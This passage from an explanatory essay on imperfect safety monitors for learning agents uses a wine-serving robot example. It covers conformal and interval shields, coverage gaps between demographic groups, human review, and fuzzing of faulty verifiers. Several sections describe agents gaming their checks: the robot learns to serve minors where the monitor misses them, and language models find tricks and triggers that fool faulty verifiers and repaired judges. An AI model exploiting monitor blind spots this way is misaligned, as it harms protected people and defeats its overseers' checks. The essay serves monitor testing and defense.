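| Taxiing | intervals | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |
| Avoiding obstacles on a grid | one estimate of each error rate | 16% | 52% | 32% |
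| Avoiding obstacles on a grid | intervals | 6% | 80% | 14% |
| Taxiing, 2025 data | intervals | 32% | 46% | 22% |
| Taxiing, 2025 data | conformal sets | 12.5% | 85.5% | 2% |

The conformal shield prevented most failures by blocking almost all actions. At its most successful setting, it completed 25% of runs, and about three quarters failed. The interval shield offered a better balance on the taxiway, but its formal guarantee is weak. With a required probability of 0.95 per step, it guarantees only a 36% chance of staying safe for 20 steps, although 66% of the actual runs did. It was also too slow to run in the two largest tests. In one of these, a pole-balancing test, the readings nearly identified the true state, and all the shields that could run completed 97% to 99% of attempts without getting stuck. Where better perception is available, it therefore helps more than a more sophisticated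 shield.

An aircraft that gets stuck can stop and call a human operator. At the party, a guest gets no wine each time the agent gets stuck.

### Guarantees that hold only on average

A conformal guarantee requires *exchangeability*, which roughly means that the cases the monitor processes later come from the same mix as the calibration cases. A robot changes that mix as it learns. Suppose the set contains the right label for 97% of guests at ordinary tables and 60% at the dim table. If 5% of the calibration pictures come from the dim table, overall coverage is about 95%. If the robot then learns to make half its deliveries there, coverage falls to 78.5%, even though the classifier and the lighting have not changed.

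Scarbro and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest collecting new data with the shield in place, recalibrating and repeating, but leave open whether this would establish the guarantee. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) points out that every policy update breaks exchangeability, so its method widens the safety margin in proportion to how much the policy has changed. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) discusses reweighting calibration cases to match the new policy, but notes that the necessary quantities are hard to calculate for high-dimensional data, which would include camera images.

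The interval shield avoids part of the problem because it estimates error rates separately for each true state. Visiting a state more often doesn't change the rate at which the classifier misreads it. For the party, though, the designer would have to treat "minor at the dim table" and "minor elsewhere" as different states, because the miss rate for a combined state would rise as the robot moved toward the dim table. The intervals also may not cover a change in the error rates themselves, such as when a lamp fails.

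Coverage can differ between people as well as between tables. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) gives the example of a skin-image classifier whose patients are 95% white and 5% Black. Its 90% guarantee can hold when coverage is 92% for the white patients and 62% for the Black patients. On real skin images, the overall guarantee held, but the sets for melanoma cases contained the right diagnosis less often than promised.

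One remedy is to calibrate each group separately, but this requires enough people in each group. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) tried it on 12 groups defined by race and education, with a coverage target of 90%. Under a single calibration, coverage ranged from 86.7% for Black college graduates to 92.3% for people classed as Asian or other with some college education. Separate calibration raised coverage for Black college graduates to 92.5% but widened the overall gap between groups, because cutoffs based on few people vary more by chance. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) found that, in predictions about Alzheimer's disease, the range for a rare group could shrink to a fifth of its usual width and miss that group's true values. It recommends widening the range only for groups that need it, and never making it narrower than the pooled range. For one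 genetic grouping, a single range wide enough for the hardest group to cover would have made everyone's range 1.2 times as wide.

With equal coverage, minors in every group get the same protection, but adults whose ages are harder to estimate are still refused more often. Take two groups whose mean absolute errors in estimated age are 1.8 and 3.3 years, about the range NIST found between men born in Eastern Europe and women born in East Africa. Suppose errors follow a bell curve, and the designer wants at most 5% of people just short of 18 to pass in either group. The cutoff is then an estimated age of 21.7 for the first group and 24.8 for the second. On their 22nd birthdays, 55% of the first group and 25% of the second would pass. Applying the stricter cutoff to everyone would lower the first group's pass rate at that age to 11% without helping anyone in the second.

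### Handing doubtful cases to a person

The monitor can abstain on a doubtful guest and let a person decide, rather than refuse the guest, which machine learning researchers call *selective classification*. Abstaining usually makes the remaining automatic decisions more accurate on average, but *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) shows that it can widen the gaps in accuracy between groups. For example, if the classifier misclassifies some teenagers with high confidence, abstaining on uncertain cases doesn't catch those errors.

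People who are hard to classify also go through a different procedure. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this under British law, using loans and predictions of reoffending as examples. Predictions are less certain for groups with little training data, so a neutral rule such as "refer every uncertain case" sends members of those groups to human review more often, and that review is slower and less consistent. Sargeant and colleagues argue that this can be indirect discrimination under the Equality Act 2010 unless the operator shows that the rule is a proportionate way to reach a legitimate aim. A court would ask about less harmful alternatives, such as recalibrating the model or setting thresholds by group.

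They prefer *selective friction*, in which the reviewer always receives the prediction, with a warning when it is uncertain. This keeps everyone in the same procedure, but no one knows whether it improves decisions. Sargeant and colleagues cite evidence that most human overrides are no better than random or favor people who already have an advantage. A warning may therefore encourage a prejudiced reviewer to overrule a favorable prediction.

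Giving reviewers a prediction set instead of a warning has a similar weakness. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024) found in experiments that the sets usually improved participants' judgments, but less so for older people and people of unknown age. For these groups, sets designed to give equal coverage sometimes made judgments worse.

Human review should work better for age checks than for lending or sentencing, because a reviewer can check a guest's date of birth on an ID card but can't look up whether a borrower will default next year. This advantage disappears if the reviewer just guesses from the guest's face. The legal risk comes from adults of one sex or ethnic group having to prove their age more often than others. A rule against serving minors isn't itself the problem, because the act doesn't protect people under 18 from age discrimination in services.

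Review also changes what the robot learns. Suppose a delivery takes one minute and a review adds four, and the monitor refers 10% of guests at table A and 40% at table B. A drink then takes an average of 1.4 minutes at A and 2.6 at B, so a robot with limited time learns to serve table A first, as it does with a shield. The designer could avoid this by having a person finish the referred deliveries and crediting the robot for them.

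An appeal comes after the decision, as when a misclassified ChatGPT user proves their age to leave the teen version. With a learning agent, a successful appeal helps only if it also cancels the agent's penalty. At table B, with *k* = 5, the robot would resume serving if more than 53% of wrongly flagged adults appealed successfully. But when the monitor flags a serving afterward, the guest already has the wine and little reason to complain. The harm falls on guests the robot later avoids, who have no decision to appeal because the monitor never judged them. Under a shield, a refused guest does have a reason to appeal, but has to show a document that other guests didn't need.

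### Testing the monitor before and after training

Some errors are easier to find before an agent starts learning from them. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, adapts *fuzzing*, a software-testing method that feeds a program many deliberately awkward inputs. Ray generated many kinds of wrong answers, ran each through a faulty checker and a stricter one, and recorded where they disagreed. The faulty checkers accepted 83% of wrong mathematics answers, 87% of wrong software commands and 56% of wrong programs, while the stricter ones accepted none. Requiring an explicitly marked final answer reduced the mathematics figure to 23%. Without this repair, a search that was told only whether the checker accepted each answer found a wrong answer that passed within two tries in 94 of 100 trials.

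Ray planted most of these faults and used simple search programs, instead of training a language model, to test what behavior they would encourage. A check of existing software gives more realistic figures. The open-source program math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers, all of which mentioned the right number without marking it as final. A stricter program accepted none of them and still accepted all 40 right answers. But it could read only 76 of the 100 answers, while math-verify could read 90, so it might reject valid answers in other formats. A stricter monitor of people could similarly turn away adults whose appearance is unusual for the system, and only a test that records false alarms by group would reveal this.

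Before the robot's training begins, testers at the party would do the equivalent of fuzzing by seating people of known age at every table, in different light, with and without glasses or a hat. They would look for places and appearances where the monitor regularly errs.

Testing a monitor beforehand isn't enough, because the errors that matter depend on what the agent does later. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the agent's own output at the start and end of training. They cite a verifier that, outside reinforcement learning, rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. Repairs can also be incomplete. In one study in their survey, researchers retrained a judge on the tricks that had fooled it. In later training, its false acceptances fell from an average of 655 per run to 42, and none of the runs collapsed because of them. But a new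 search found tricks that fooled the repaired judge 9% to 31% of the time.

An audit of the party robot has to check guests' real ages, including at deliveries the monitor passed. In the example with the dim table and the window, 20 of the trained robot's 830 unflagged deliveries were to minors. Checking the guest's card at a random 10% of these deliveries would have an 88% chance of finding at least one minor, but about 80 adults would also have to show a card. The auditor must also send some drinks to tables the robot now avoids, or the log will contain no evidence of false alarms there.

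Random checks can also teach the robot directly. If a person checks a share *h* of deliveries at the dim table, and each confirmed violation brings a penalty *K*, the robot stops gaining from serving minors there once *hK* exceeds *g*. With *g* = 1 and checks on one delivery in twenty, *K* has to exceed 20. A card check rarely raises a false alarm, so even a penalty this large hardly discourages permitted service. This calculation assumes that the robot receives the penalty often enough to learn from it. Language models have needed much more frequent checks. Gupta and Joshi report that with a correct verifier at every tenth training step, runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. Preventing collapse required a correct verifier at every second step, and even then the model kept using the trigger.

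### Not judging faces

The host can also take age and identity out of the monitor's task. Someone at the door checks each guest's card and gives adults a wristband, and everyone gets one drink token. The robot may hand wine only to a guest with a wristband, and it collects a token for each drink. The monitor then has to recognize only wristbands and tokens, not faces, so it can't confuse twins or mistake a woman of twenty for a girl of sixteen. The host doesn't need to store any names or pictures from the cards.

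The robot can still make errors under this arrangement. A minor can borrow a wristband, a guest can give away a token, and a sleeve can hide the band from the camera. If guests at one table often lend their wristbands, the robot can learn that serving minors there goes unpunished, as it did at the dim table. But the errors no longer depend on a person's face, and the host can reduce some of them with cheap measures such as bands that tear when removed.

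Everyone has to show a card, including a 60-year-old whom any camera would have passed, and adults without a document get no wine. How much burden this adds compared with using a camera depends on the guests' ages. At a threshold of 25, even one of the best age estimators in NIST's test stops 88% of 20-year-olds, so a camera would spare few guests at a student party from showing a card. It would spare nearly all the guests at a retirement party, but the host there could also just assume that everyone is an adult.

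The host can instead leave alcohol out of the robot's job and have a person pour the wine. The robot then gets no reward for serving wine to a minor, and a wrong label can't stop it from serving lemonade to an adult. But the robot saves the host less work than intended, and protecting minors depends on the judgment of whoever is pouring.
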